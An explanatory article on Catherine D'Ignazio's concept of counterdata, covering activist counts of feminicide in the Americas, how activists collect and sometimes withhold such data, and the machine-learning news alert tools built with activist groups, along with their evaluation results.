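# Counterdata and counterdata science in the work of Catherine D'Ignazio

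## What official data, missing data and counterdata mean

Counterdata are data that people outside government compile when official figures are missing, incomplete or disputed. Examples include the public map on which María Salguero has plotted killings of women in Mexico since 2016, and the statistics on lynching in the United States that the journalist Ida B. Wells published in 1895. The concept in its present form comes from *Data Feminism* (2020), in which Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein set out seven principles for taking unequal power into account when working with data. *Data Feminism for AI* (Klein and D'Ignazio, 2024) restated these principles for artificial intelligence. D'Ignazio, an urban planning scholar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), directs its Data + Feminism Lab. Much of her later work, including the book *Counting Feminicide* (2024), concerns activists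 in the Americas who keep their own records of gender-related killings.

### Feminicide

Feminicide is the killing of a woman or girl, including a transgender woman, for reasons connected with her gender. Husbands and former partners commit a large share of these killings, but D'Ignazio also uses the term for killings by relatives and organised crime, racist and homophobic killings, and suicides that someone else induced. Johnson reports this wider usage in *Counting Feminicide*, an account of a talk D'Ignazio gave under her book's title.

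D'Ignazio, Cruxên and colleagues (2022), in *Feminicide and counterdata production*, trace the older word, "femicide", to the feminist writers Radford and Russell, who classed femicide as a form of sexual violence. Latin American activists and scholars changed the word to *feminicidio*, "feminicide", so that it also covered the state, which may enable the killing through omission, negligence or complicity. They had in mind cases like those in Ciudad Juárez, a factory town on Mexico's northern border. According to D'Ignazio and Klein in *The Power Chapter*, the first chapter of *Data Feminism*, nearly four hundred women were murdered there between 1993 and 2005, and three of the murders led to convictions.

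The choice of "feminicide" over "femicide" matters for data because, if the state is among the accused, its own count of the deaths comes from an interested party. There is also no agreed rule for what to count. Many Latin American countries have written feminicide into law, but D'Ignazio said in MIT News' *3 Questions* (2024) that no single legal or activist definition is definitive.

### The four data terms

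*Official data* are data that states, international institutions and other governing bodies produce. The term implies nothing about quality. *Missing data* are data that institutions neglect to collect, maintain or publish, even though the data matter to the well-being of significant groups. *Counterdata* are data that civil society produces to make up for missing data or to challenge official data. *Counterdata science* is the practice of producing and using counterdata for political ends, often with conventional tools such as spreadsheets, databases and maps.

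Statisticians also use the term "missing data", for blank cells in a table that they can estimate from the cells around them. D'Ignazio uses it in a different sense, and not only for data that don't exist. *Missing Data* (Jungs de Almeida, Klein and D'Ignazio, 2024) includes data that are sparse, out of date, hard to obtain or deliberately removed. In one of the paper's examples, each Brazilian state records how many people its police kill but does not publish the figures, so a group of journalists and researchers regularly obtains them under an access-to-information law. In 2021, 11 of the 26 states either had not recorded the race of the people killed or would not release it.

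The 2022 paper defined missing data by their relevance to people's well-being, while the 2024 essay defines them by neglect despite social and political demands for them. Most of the familiar cases meet both definitions. In 1980, for example, under Argentina's military dictatorship, more than 12,000 people signed a petition for a list of those whom the regime had detained and disappeared. The information mattered to the families' well-being, and the families were demanding it.

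Other cases pass only one of the two tests. If nobody recorded how often people with dementia fail to reach a doctor, and nobody had campaigned about it, those data would be missing by the test of well-being but not by the test of demand. Communities also sometimes withhold data, as an Indigenous-led organisation did when the US federal government sought its database of missing and murdered Indigenous people. Jungs de Almeida and colleagues count such data as missing from the government's side, because they treat missingness as a relation between whoever makes the demand and whoever receives it. The data would not count as missing under the 2022 wording, which requires neglect, because nobody has neglected them.

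Demands leave traces, such as petitions, that outsiders can check, whereas people can argue indefinitely about what is relevant to well-being. But a definition based on demand excludes groups too weak or too frightened to demand anything, and they are presumably among those with most to gain from a count. The 2022 wording is therefore safer as a general definition.

### How power produces missing data

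D'Ignazio and Klein use the "matrix of domination", which the American sociologist Patricia Hill Collins introduced in *Black Feminist Thought* (1990), to explain why the gaps fall where they do. It divides power into four domains: structural (laws and policies), disciplinary (the bureaucracies that carry them out), hegemonic (culture, media and ideas) and interpersonal (individuals' daily experiences).

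Feminicide data can go missing whether or not the law defines the crime. Where no statute defines it, the death is counted as a homicide and no one has to record the motive. Narrow statutes or statistical categories can also leave out cases. Official data in the European Union, for example, mostly cover killings by intimate partners and overlook other feminicides. Mexico has a feminicide law, but D'Ignazio and Klein found no specific policy requiring federal or local authorities to collect adequate information.

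Official data also miss cases because of how officials enforce the law. Police fail to investigate, offices pass responsibility to one another, and officials interpret the statute in their own way. In Brazil, the journalism project Uma por Uma documented dozens more gender-related killings than the legal system had classified as feminicides. D'Ignazio and colleagues attribute the difference to how police and judicial officials interpreted the law.

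Culture and media contribute to missing data less directly. After Lesvy Osorio, a 22-year-old student, was killed in 2017, the Mexico City prosecutor's office announced on social media that she drank, used drugs and lived with her boyfriend outside marriage. Such publicity, or a lack of coverage, weakens the political will to measure the problem. It also makes counterdata less complete, since most activists work from news reports. In the interpersonal domain, the violence devastates families and often leaves them unwilling to go to the authorities, so some cases never reach officials.

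The failures reinforce one another, because an office that does not record these deaths faces no legal penalty and therefore has little reason to start.

Hill Collins (2017), in *The Difference That Power Makes*, presents the domains of power as tools for analysis. Here they help sort the mechanisms by which cases go missing, but they don't show how many cases each mechanism loses. *Understudied and underaddressed*, a review article on femicide research, cites United Nations findings that 133 member states break down homicides by the victim's sex, but that four in ten killings of women lack the context needed to identify a femicide, such as the relationship between killer and victim. A statistics office might offer a more mundane explanation for this gap, blaming its forms and its budget. Jungs de Almeida and colleagues would reply that setting a budget involves deciding what deserves to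 be counted.

The reply is convincing for Mexico, where the data remained poor even after a special government commission produced fourteen volumes on femicide and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled against the state in 2009. It is harder to assess as a general law. D'Ignazio and Klein call missing data "a regular and expected outcome" in every society with unequal power relations. Every society has such relations, so no comparison could prove the claim wrong.

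### Where the idea came from

The practice is much older than the book. In *The Red Record*, Wells compiled figures on lynching from newspaper reports. She also exposed the accusations of rape, theft or assault, most of them false, that white people used to justify the killings. Later counterdata projects likewise count cases and attack the official story about them.

D'Ignazio and Klein describe a second American precursor in *Collect, Analyze, Imagine, Teach*, the *Data Feminism* chapter that presents compiling counterdata as one of four ways to challenge power. In 1971 the Detroit Geographic Expedition and Institute, an alliance of young Black residents and white academic geographers, published a map of the places where commuters had run over Black children. White drivers had killed six children at a single corner in six months. No one published even basic information about the deaths,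 so Gwendolyn Warren, the local organiser who led the work, built up political contacts who could get the times, places and names from the police department. Counterdata may therefore consist largely of facts from official files.

The artist Mimi Onuoha supplied the idea of missing data. Her *Library of Missing Datasets* (2016) is a filing cabinet of labelled but empty folders, including one for people excluded from public housing because of criminal records. The labels name datasets that one would expect a society with so much data to have, and Onuoha takes these gaps as evidence of that society's biases and indifferences.

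"Counter-data" was also in use before 2020. After a police officer killed Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, in 2014, it emerged that nobody knew how many people the police killed across the United States each year. *Bad Data*, an essay by a research team in Los Angeles, describes how this led the team to find out what records existed for their own county. In *The conundrum of police officer-involved homicides* (2016), they report on a "counter data action", an event where local people looked for the limits of the police homicide data and proposed new ways to interpret them. The participants were criticising an existing dataset more than building a rival one, but D'Ignazio's definition includes both activities.

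### Neighbouring terms and hard cases

*Data Feminism* loosely groups counterdata, data activism, "statactivism" and citizen science as names that scholars have given to data collection from the ground up. The terms are worth distinguishing because each emphasizes a different feature.

"Open data" describes terms of access that let anyone obtain and reuse the data. A ministry can publish official data openly, while activists can keep their counterdata private. "Citizen science" describes who gathers the data. Birdwatchers who send their sightings to a government survey are citizen scientists, though they aren't opposing the government. The label can overlap with counterdata, as in LSE's *Citizen science and crowdsourced data collection, not government statistics* (2017), which applies it to unofficial counts of US police killings. "Data activism" is the broadest of these terms and covers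 any political action that uses data. It can preserve official data rather than counter them, as when volunteers with the Environmental Data & Governance Initiative archived 200 terabytes from US government websites in 2016 and 2017 because they feared the Trump administration would delete the data.

It is harder to say whether a newspaper's database counts as counterdata. *The Washington Post* launched Fatal Force, its record of people shot dead by US police, in 2015, and Bhargava, Suresh and colleagues, in *News as Data for Activists*, place it in a tradition that goes back to Wells. The *Post* is a large newspaper, not a grassroots group, but Jungs de Almeida and colleagues include journalists in civil society. Federal data also undercounted police killings because, according to USC Schaeffer's *Police homicides in the United States*, some departments report nothing and others leave out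 deaths. Fatal Force therefore qualifies, unless counterdata must have a political aim. Jungs de Almeida and colleagues do emphasise such an aim, and a newsroom might well deny having one. Counterdata can also be incomplete. For 2015, LSE gives an unofficial count of 1,146 deaths at police hands, while USC Schaeffer, using the Fatal Encounters database, gives 1,567.

Insiders don't fit neatly into the definition because it refers to civil society. D'Ignazio and colleagues cite research by Pine and Liboiron in which the data activists were insiders and experts who wanted to reframe a political problem. The sensible test is whose authority backs the data. A police analyst who compiles a list against her department's wishes is producing counterdata, but the list becomes official data if the department adopts it. Something close to this happened in Argentina. The Brazilian-based organisation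 CLAMOR had collected about 7,000 names of the disappeared, and after the dictatorship the state used them as the basis for its own search, which arrived at 8,961. Human rights groups, which put the total at 30,000, then contested the official list.

Under some definitions, counterdata can serve a bad cause. If an anti-immigrant group compiled crimes by foreigners and accused the government of hiding the true number, its list would meet Seyi Olojo's definition, which Jungs de Almeida and colleagues adopt: "data that is collected in contestation of a dominant institution or ideology". It would also meet D'Ignazio's definition, because it challenges official data. A review of *Data Feminism* in American Scientist requires that counterdata combat existing imbalances of power, which would exclude the list on most views of who holds power. Jungs de Almeida and colleagues concede that groups with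 other ideologies can take up the idea of missing data, but they tie their own version to social justice.

"Counterdata" is better defined to include data collected for bad causes. Otherwise people would have to agree on the politics before they could agree on whether a dataset was counterdata. D'Ignazio has a separate name for work with the aims she favours, restorative/transformative data science, which seeks to help harmed communities heal and to end the conditions that harmed them. "Counterdata" can therefore remain a descriptive term, without implying that the data are accurate or their purpose good.

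### When two counts differ

Activists' totals usually exceed official ones, but the difference is not a count of the deaths that the state missed. In an invented example, an official register lists 100 feminicides in a year, under a law that covers only killings by intimate partners. Activists, who use a broader definition, list 160. Some or all of the difference could come from killings that the law does not cover. Matching the two lists name by name would show which deaths appear on only one of them.

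| Illustrative cases | In the register | In the activists' list |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the law, on both lists | 90 | 90 |
| Fit the law, missing from the register | 0 | 25 |
| Fit the law, missing from the activists' list | 10 | 0 |
| Fall outside the law | 0 | 45 |
| Total | 100 | 160 |

The activists' list has 60 more cases than the register because it includes 45 that fall outside the legal definition and 25 that the register missed, but lacks 10 that the register has. The 45 reflect a dispute over definition, so adding them to the register would require a change in the law, not better police record-keeping. The 25 are a true undercount by the state's own standard, which a change in the law would not fix. Together the lists contain 125 cases that fit the law, of which the register has 80 per cent and the activists have 92 per cent.

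Both parts of the gap matter politically. Yuce (2026), reviewing *Counting Feminicide*, argues that data activism both fills holes in official data and contests the authority to decide which deaths are recognised and how they are classified. That dispute is over the 45 cases. But if an activist tells a minister "you missed 60", the minister can easily answer the charge.

Some deaths may be on neither list. A standard method, capture–recapture, estimates the full total from the overlap as 100 × 115 ÷ 90, or about 128 cases that fit the law, three more than anyone has found. The method assumes that being on one list makes a death no more or less likely to be on the other. That assumption is doubtful here because activists rely on the news and reporters rely on the police. A death that the police ignore will tend to be missing from both lists, so 128 is probably too low.

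This arithmetic requires case-by-case records from both sides, which are often unavailable. Cerqua, Letta and colleagues (2026) explain in *Public salience mobilizes nationwide responses to violence against women* that Italy's Interior Ministry collects homicide data but does not make the records public, and that the records do not systematically include motive. The compilers of the unofficial lists do not always agree on which cases to include. Outsiders can therefore compare Italy's totals, but cannot tell how much of the difference comes from definitions and how much from deaths that one side missed.

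## How activists produce counterdata on feminicide, and when they withhold it

Two people can read the same newspapers for a year and compile different lists of feminicides, because each decides where to look, what to record and which deaths to include. D'Ignazio and colleagues interviewed ten activist and civil society organisations in six countries for their 2022 study of these decisions. The publisher's press release, *Researchers recognize activists' work using data science to monitor and challenge feminicide* (2022), mentions activists from the United States, Puerto Rico, Spain, Bolivia and Brazil.

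Helena Suárez Val, one of the study's authors, is an activist who has monitored feminicide in Uruguay through the news for more than ten years (Gao, Cruxên and colleagues, 2026, *Reimagining Data Work*). In an interview on the podcast Reimagining the Internet (*Do You Want to Use Data to Fight for Justice?*), D'Ignazio calls her method solidarity, meaning that she sides with the activists and tries to be useful to them. The study is therefore a sympathetic account by people close to the work, which makes it good evidence of what activists do but weaker evidence of how well their methods perform.

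The study divides the work into three stages: researching, recording and remembering.

### Researching

María Salguero, who maps killings of women in Mexico, at first used only media reports. D'Ignazio told Reimagining the Internet that Salguero spends two to four hours a day running Google searches and going through particular newspapers. Many of these papers are tabloids, whose coverage of the killings is sensational and misogynist but includes the details she needs.

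Salguero takes her search terms from the language newspapers use. According to IQ Latino's *One only woman is mapping the femicides of all of Mexico*, she set up Google alerts for "woman murdered", "woman stabbed", "woman's remains", "woman's corpse", "woman dismembered", "girl murdered" and "feminicide". An alert for "feminicide" alone would miss stories that don't use the legal term, such as a report that police found a woman's remains by a road. The broader phrases also return killings unrelated to gender, so Salguero has to read the articles to tell them apart.

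Early tabloid reports are often wrong about basic facts, so activists check them against other sources. As Salguero became known, people also began sending her cases. She now has a network of tipsters, including some in government, and belongs to several WhatsApp groups that monitor killings.

Bhargava and colleagues report that local outlets cover more cases, in more detail, than national ones. But Cruxên, Jungs de Almeida and D'Ignazio (2023), in *Data activism against feminicide*, found that the press concentrates on high-profile cases and pays less attention to murders in poorer communities. Articles often leave out a victim's race or Indigenous identity and often misgender transgender victims. Some Black and Indigenous media circulate only on Facebook, as PDF files or offline, where a web search is unlikely to find them.

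Groups that record Indigenous victims therefore use many sources besides the news. Annita Lucchesi of the Sovereign Bodies Institute, an Indigenous research organisation in the United States, told A&E that its staff used police reports, missing persons databases, freedom of information requests, social media and tribal archives. They also built relationships with Native families, which she considered the institute's distinguishing strength. The institute's database held 4,749 names in August 2021.

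Activist groups can't always get data from official sources. In Alaska, Charlene Aqpik Apok wanted to read the names of missing and murdered Indigenous people at a rally and found that no government agency had kept track of them. She founded Data for Indigenous Justice in 2020 and built a database with help from villagers, friends and relatives. ProPublica reports that state officials later refused to give an Alaska Native group a list of the murders state police had investigated.

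### Recording

To record a case, activists usually copy the relevant details from a news article into a spreadsheet or database, one field at a time. Salguero pastes them into a form on her own website and looks for more than 100 pieces of information about each case.

Activists depart furthest from the law in their choice of fields. Cruxên and colleagues note that legislation may exclude the killing of trans women, or feminicides in public places. A group that records such deaths as feminicides uses a definition that its country's courts do not. Activists also adapt their categories to local forms of violence. A Colombian group has categories for violence against migrants, because so many refugees have arrived from Venezuela, and subcategories for violence connected with the drug trade. La Red Feminista Antimilitarista, another of the groups D'Ignazio studied, developed its own theory of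 "neoliberal feminicidal violence" to guide its work.

These local categories make a dataset more informative about one place but harder to combine with others. If a group adds a category in its fifth year, it must also reread the cases from the first four years. Otherwise, an apparent rise in that kind of killing may only reflect when the group began recording it.

### Remembering

Activists also use the data to commemorate the dead. Dawn Wilcox, who runs Women Count USA, spends many hours looking for photographs of the women in her database, according to Johnson. Another activist described her database to D'Ignazio as a sacred space.

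In *Data artivism and feminicide* (2023), Suárez Val, D'Ignazio and colleagues describe three projects that turned such records into art. No Estamos Todas ("we are not all here"), a collective that began in Mexico, invites volunteers to draw each victim and asks them to show the beauty in her life instead of the crime. In Uruguay in 2020, the textile artists Alejandra García and Marby Blanco posted each participant a piece of linen, the name of a woman killed the year before, and her row from Suárez Val's dataset. Participants embroidered the names in red, and the artists joined the pieces into a banner more than ten metres long for an International Women's Day march. Also in 2020, Colectiva SJF, a feminist collective, painted the first names of hundreds of victims across Mexico City's main square.

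In the Uruguayan project, each embroiderer spent hours with a single row of the dataset, which represented one woman. The artists wanted participants to get to know that woman a little. Embroidery suited this purpose better than a bar chart, which would have shown the total at a glance but nothing about any individual woman.

D'Ignazio said that every activist the team interviewed spoke of the work's heavy emotional burden, because the sources describe in detail how women died, how their bodies were found and how their children reacted. Many groups have developed ways to look after their members. Some activists also have other caring duties. Carmen Castelló, a retired social worker, looks after her grand-niece and other young relatives while compiling what Johnson calls the most reliable data available on feminicide in Puerto Rico.

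### How *Counting Feminicide* changed the model

After the first ten organisations, the team continued its interviews and had spoken to 23 groups in 12 countries by October 2021 (D'Ignazio, *What is feminist data science?*, 2021). By late 2023, Cruxên and colleagues counted 41 activists and groups in 18 countries. D'Ignazio used these additional interviews in *Counting Feminicide* (2024), where she replaced the three stages with four: resolving, researching, recording, and refusing/using.

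In the resolving stage, a group decides to start and works out why the deaths are happening and how data might help to change that. The researching and recording stages remain, though researching now includes emotional work and team members' care for one another. Refusing/using, the last stage, covers where the data go and who may use them. Remembering, previously a separate stage, is now one of five purposes within that stage, alongside repairing, reframing, revolting and reforming. D'Ignazio does not present the stages as a fixed sequence, and a group may return to its founding questions after years of recording.

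The new version is more useful for judging the data. The 2022 model began with the search for cases, but by then a group has already chosen its definition of feminicide and its political aims, which affect how many cases it counts. The model also had no obvious place for a group that collects data and then declines to release them.

The book calls this kind of work restorative/transformative data science. According to Gao and colleagues, restoration deals with the shorter-term consequences of violence, and transformation with the longer-term conditions that produce it. The Uruguayan banner is mostly restorative. The 2015 demand by Argentina's Ni Una Menos ("not one woman less") movement for a national register of feminicides is closer to transformation.

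Yuce considers the concept the book's central theoretical contribution. She contrasts it with "ethical AI" and "responsible data science", which in her view often reduce harm while leaving the same companies and states in control of the data. She was also persuaded by the book's refusal to treat better data as a solution to inequality. One chapter opens with a spoof news item about an MIT professor who has solved feminicide. However, the concept is easier to use as a statement of aims than as a standard. A group can ask a bereaved family whether a memorial helped them, but showing that a database had weakened the structural causes of violence would be very difficult, as would saying how long to wait before deciding that it hadn't.

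A further study, *Geographies of missing data*, examines the role of place. It covers 33 monitoring efforts in 15 countries, mainly in Latin America, and finds similar patterns across borders in where feminicides go unrecorded. Activists respond by mapping the neglected places, describing the setting of each death and forming networks with groups abroad. Like the earlier interviewees, they also treat their databases as places of memory. Because the study belongs to the same line of research and shares a National Science Foundation grant with the team's later work, it broadens the first study's findings more than it independently confirms them.

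### When activists withhold data

*Data Feminism* describes a "paradox of exposure", in which the people who stand to gain most from being counted are also put in the most danger by it. In cases of feminicide, the woman is dead, so the danger is mainly to others. Her children may live near the killer or his relatives, and her community may have good reasons to distrust the police. A detailed public record might help get her death recognised, but it might also make all of them easier to find.

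The Sovereign Bodies Institute controlled access to its data. Its rules, set out in *Request Data*, required applicants to explain who they were, whether they were Indigenous or worked with an Indigenous community, which records they needed and what they would do with them. Policymakers and journalists had to answer the same questions. The institute described its data as sacred and turned away anyone who had not shown that they could care for the data in keeping with Indigenous values. It also cited families' right to have their relatives' stories handled sensitively. From 2023 it reviewed requests twice a year, and applicants could appeal to its board.

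Other Indigenous groups set different limits on sharing data. Starla Thompson built a database of local cases for the Waking Women Healing Institute, which also works with D'Ignazio's lab. *Justice Delayed* (Kruse, 2025) reports that she uses it to decide where to offer services, and that the institute occasionally shares it with police to help an investigation. Both organisations put the interests of Indigenous families first, so they probably differ on a practical question, whether sharing a particular record with a particular recipient will do more good than harm.

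Activists can also share only part of their data. Colectiva SJF painted just first names in the square, which commemorated the women without identifying their families to strangers. A group could also publish totals by region and keep the case files private.

Withholding individual records makes a group's data less credible, because outsiders have to take its total on trust. When Salguero publishes individual cases, a sceptical official can check them for errors. Withholding is often still justified for a list of Indigenous victims, since exposure could harm their families, but the group then needs another way to show that its count is sound, such as letting a trusted outsider inspect the files.

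### How far to trust the counts

The interviews explain how activists find and classify cases, but could not measure how many feminicides the activists miss or how many deaths they misclassify, or show whether the counts changed any policy.

One can compare the published totals for Mexico to some extent without matching the lists name by name. El Universal printed Salguero's figures beside those of the national public security secretariat.

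| Year | Salguero | Official count of alleged feminicides |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | about 2,400 | 602 |
| 2017 | about 2,400 | 741 |
| 2018 | more than 2,500 | 891 |
| 2019 | 3,825 | 976 |

The last row should not be compared with the rows above it, because it apparently covers all murders of women. Salguero described the 3,825 as women murdered in the country. She told the newspaper that murders of women had risen by 6 per cent between 2018 and 2019, but an increase from 2,500 to 3,825 is about 53 per cent. Her earlier totals are also somewhat uncertain. They add up to about 7,300 for the three years to the end of 2018, while IQ Latino gives 6,583 cases on her map for January 2016 to January 2019.

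In the first three rows, the official count rose by 48 per cent between 2016 and 2018, while Salguero's rose by only about 4 per cent. If the number of killings had grown by nearly half, her list should have grown a good deal too, especially as more people were sending her tips. More likely, the authorities were classifying more of the deaths as feminicides. An imperfect unofficial count can therefore help to interpret an official one, as long as its compiler keeps using the same definition.

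A list based on news reports has the same gaps as the news. Bhargava and colleagues accept this, but reply that activists look for what the reports imply and reclassify cases that reporters presented as isolated crimes. This helps with biased wording, but not with deaths that no outlet reported. The gaps also change over time. If newspapers start covering feminicide more closely after a large protest, or a compiler finds more informants, the count will rise even when the number of killings does not.

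D'Ignazio said that most of the activists in her book recognise that they cannot match the scale of a state institution, and that they count partly to attract attention and press the government to do the job. An incomplete list can't establish a national rate, but it can show that an official register has missed particular women.

Groups define feminicide differently, so nobody can simply add up or rank their totals. *Understudied and underaddressed* finds that conflicting definitions across European countries also hamper research into how common femicide is. *Femicide and Necrodata* (2026) argues that different ways of recording deaths can produce contradictory values for risk and mortality.

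Figures from Data Cívica, a Mexican feminist organisation that works with data, can be cited to argue that lethal violence against women has risen slightly or that it has soared, depending on the definition used. By the organisation's own method, Mexico had 1.38 feminicides per 100,000 women in 2023, 34 per cent more than in 2006. The rate for all homicides of women was 5.5, or 2.3 times the 2006 level. The feminicide rate is only about a quarter of the homicide rate, so unofficial counts do not always use the broadest definitions.

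D'Ignazio replies that definitions vary because the violence does, and that a single global standard would discard what local groups know. According to Johnson, activists do find data standards useful, although they often create their own categories as well. When Gao and colleagues asked activists and journalists to label news stories together in several languages, they had to limit how much local context the labels could reflect. They call the agreement they worked towards a "tactical consensus". For counts of deaths, the most promising compromise is to record basic facts, such as the victim's relationship to the killer, separately from the judgement that a death was feminicide. Other researchers could then apply their own definition to the same cases, if the group lets them see those cases.

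Salguero spends two to four hours a day on her searches, or 730 to 1,460 hours a year. Much of this labour is voluntary, and a project that depends on one person can end when she falls ill or burns out. Cruxên and colleagues want governments and funders to pay for continuous monitoring. The research team also organises events where activists exchange advice, and has built software to reduce the time they spend reading.

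Government money would be awkward for groups whose purpose is to hold the government to account. *About SBI* explains that the Sovereign Bodies Institute refused grants from colonial governments and extractive industries. The institute closed in 2024 after five years. Yuce questions whether projects like these can outlast academic grants. Multi-year foundation funding would avoid some of these problems, but the book gives no settled answer.

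**Refusal and legal recognition.** Activists want the law to recognise feminicide, but courts and ministries work with standardised documents, so a group that withholds its records seems to deny the state the evidence it needs. Yuce thinks no data practice can fully reconcile protection with institutional recognition. In her reading, activists who refuse to share their records are rejecting the institutions' terms, under which visibility can also bring surveillance, but they may still want recognition.

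A group can demand a national register without handing over the names in its own database, because the register depends on the state recording deaths properly in its own files. The conflict is greatest in individual cases, when a prosecutor needs information that only the activists have. Waking Women sometimes shares its data in these cases. Other groups may reasonably decline, because a family wants privacy or the group distrusts the police, and the investigation may then lose a lead.

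## Machine learning tools built to help activists collect counterdata

Activists who search the news for feminicides spend much of their time on articles that turn out to be about something else, often another violent crime. Data Against Feminicide, a research project that D'Ignazio leads with Isadora Cruxên, Silvana Fumega and Helena Suárez Val, has built software to reduce this reading. The project started in 2019–20 and brought together D'Ignazio's lab, Suárez Val's monitoring project Feminicidio Uruguay and the Latin American Initiative for Open Data. According to its profile at Ars Electronica, an Austrian arts organisation that gave it an honorary mention, the project studies how activists work, organises international meetings and designs tools with the groups that will use them, but does not itself collect data on feminicide.

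### Why activists rejected full automation

The activists did not want a program to search the news, decide which deaths were feminicides and fill in a database without anyone reading an article, although this was possible in principle. They define feminicide in different ways, so the program would either impose one group's definition on the others or need a separate version for each. They also regard witnessing each case as part of the work, which a program cannot do for them.

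*Feminicide & machine learning* (2020), an early paper from the project, aimed to automate detection only partially. Suresh (2023) explains in her MIT doctoral thesis, *Context and Participation in Machine Learning*, that the activists still make the final decision on whether an article is relevant.

Activists complain about the emotional burden of reading the articles. The tools try to remove those that add to this burden without helping anyone remember a victim, such as articles about an unrelated stabbing or repeated reports of the same killing. Activists still read about the actual cases.

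The team designed two tools with two activist groups. One, an extension for the Chrome browser, highlights names, places, dates, ages and any words the user chooses, so she can find the details for her spreadsheet faster. The other, Email Alerts, searches for new cases.

### How Email Alerts works

Bhargava and colleagues describe a system that runs through the same steps every day:

1. A group sets up a project by choosing search words, a language, a region and a set of news sources.
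2. The system runs this query on three services and downloads the full text of the matching articles. Media Cloud, an academic archive, follows more than 60,000 news sources around the world. NewsCatcher, which charges a fee, has a similar reach, and Google Alerts supplies further links.
3. A classifier gives each article a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be relevant to the group. The system drops articles that score below a threshold, which is 0.75 by default.
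4. Other software extracts the names of people, their ages and any dates.
5. The system compares titles, publication dates and the extracted details, and groups together articles that seem to describe the same event.
6. The group receives an email with links to the articles, and can look up older results on a web page.

Raising the threshold spares activists some irrelevant articles, but the system then misses more real cases. An activist can dismiss an irrelevant article in a minute, but she never sees the articles the system drops. A low threshold is therefore better for a group that wants a complete list, if its members can handle the extra reading.

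The first classifiers used logistic regression, a simple statistical method that turns features of a text into a probability. The team trained the English model on 399 labelled articles, with help from Women Count USA, and the Spanish one on 424, with help from Feminicidio Uruguay. When the team repeatedly trained each model on four-fifths of its articles and tested it on the rest, the English model classified 84.8 per cent correctly and the Spanish one 81.6 per cent. *Participatory Machine Learning Models in Feminicide News Alert Detection* (Dogan, 2022) reports a separate test on 74 articles, in which the model classified 81 per cent correctly and caught 93 per cent of the relevant ones.

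### What the pilot figures measure

By 2022, 26 groups had set up projects. The system was running almost 100 of them and processing about 100,000 stories a day. Bhargava and colleagues give details for two groups, Women Count USA and Mumalá, which monitors femicides in Argentina.

| | Women Count USA | Mumalá |
|---|---|---|
| Stories matching the query each day | about 15,000 | about 800 |
| Share that passed the classifier | 0.94% | 9% |
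| Stories passed each day (calculated) | about 140 | about 70 |

The percentages are pass rates and do not measure accuracy, since a classifier that picked 0.94 per cent of stories at random would have the same pass rate. Measuring the alerts' accuracy would require reading the 140 stories that passed and a sample of the nearly 15,000 that failed, and counting how many in each group concerned a feminicide.

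Women Count USA chose a very broad query across more than 10,000 American sources, so most of the stories it matched were bound to be irrelevant. Mumalá searched hundreds of Argentine sources and started with far fewer stories. The tenfold difference between the two rates therefore does not mean that the Spanish model was better or more lenient.

### Where the default English model failed

Seven groups tried the tools for eight weeks in spring 2021. Each week they rated how much they agreed, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), that the tools had made finding and recording cases easier or less taxing. Dogan reports average scores of 2.55 for the group tracking missing and murdered Indigenous women and girls, 2.75 for the one tracking police killings of Black women, and 2.83 for the one tracking feminicides of Black women generally. The other four groups, which recorded all feminicides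 in an area, averaged 3.86.

The groups with low scores all worked in English, but so did Women Count USA, which was satisfied. The difference therefore came from what they were looking for. A member of the Sovereign Bodies Institute wrote that "I'm actually spending more time than usual trawling through potential additions". Despite its low score, the group tracking feminicides of Black women kept using the system, and about four in ten of the articles it received were relevant.

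Dogan offers several possible explanations. Too few of the training articles may have been about Black and Indigenous women, whose deaths journalists also write about differently. The search query may have been too general. In some cases there was probably no article to find, because the press had not covered the death or had covered it in a form the system could not collect.

New training data can help only with the first of these problems. If an article does not mention that the victim was Indigenous, a classifier has little evidence of this, even with more training examples. Articles that misgender trans victims are worse, because a classifier trained on them may learn the wrong gender. Suresh concludes that such models would be less useful for recording violence against trans people, and notes that LGBTQ+ activists have worked around some gaps in coverage through community members and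 allies.

### The two-step models

*Towards Intersectional Feminist and Participatory ML* (Suresh, Movva and colleagues, 2022) describes new models built for two of the dissatisfied groups, the Sovereign Bodies Institute and the African American Policy Forum, which records Black women killed by police. Suresh's thesis describes this work at greater length.

The team first added articles from the groups' own databases as positive examples, but the new model for the Policy Forum mostly returned stories about police violence against Black men, or about police investigating other people's crimes. It had learned to recognise police violence, but its training data lacked the examples it needed to separate the killings of women from the rest. The team therefore added negative examples that closely resembled the positive ones, partly from databases of police killings such as Fatal Force and partly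 from the model's own mistakes.

The researchers also gave each article two labels instead of one. For the Policy Forum, these recorded whether the article described police violence and whether it described a feminicide. One model, trained on all the articles, estimates the probability of police violence. A second model, trained only on the articles about police violence, estimates the probability that such an article describes a feminicide. The system multiplies the two:

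score = P(police violence) × P(feminicide, given police violence)

If the two probabilities were 0.9 and 0.8, the article would score 0.72, just below the default threshold. An article about a husband who killed his wife would score low at the first step, and an article about police shooting a man would score low at the second. For the Sovereign Bodies Institute, the first step looks for Indigenous news or mentions of the movement for missing and murdered Indigenous women.

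The team compared this design with a single model trained on the same articles to recognise the combination directly. The table's ranking score is the area under the precision–recall curve, a standard measure of how well a model ranks relevant articles above irrelevant ones, where 1 is perfect.

| | Policy Forum | Sovereign Bodies Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking score, single model | 0.881 | 0.894 |
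| Ranking score, two-step model | 0.921 | 0.920 |
| Relevant among the top 100, single model | 97% | 96% |
| Relevant among the top 100, two-step model | 99% | 97% |
| Relevant in live use, two-step model, December 2021 | 12 of 37 | 10 of 20 |

The live results were much worse than the laboratory results because about a third of the labelled articles were relevant, whereas almost none of the articles in a day's news are. With so few relevant articles, even a small error rate produces more false alarms than real cases. The live results were still clearly better than those of the pilot, when the default model had found almost nothing for these two groups.

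It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the two-step design, because the team changed both the training data and the design between the pilot and December 2021. Only the laboratory comparison isolates the effect of the design, which raised the ranking score by 0.040 for one group and 0.026 for the other. The better training examples may well have contributed more.

Some of the remaining mistakes were understandable. During the test, the news covered the trial of Kim Potter, a white policewoman who had shot a Black man, Daunte Wright, and the model mistook Potter for a woman who had been killed. The team added 30 false alarms of this sort to the training data. The ranking score then fell by 6 per cent because the test had become harder, but the model raised fewer new false alarms in live use. A laboratory score is therefore a poor guide to which model an activist should use.

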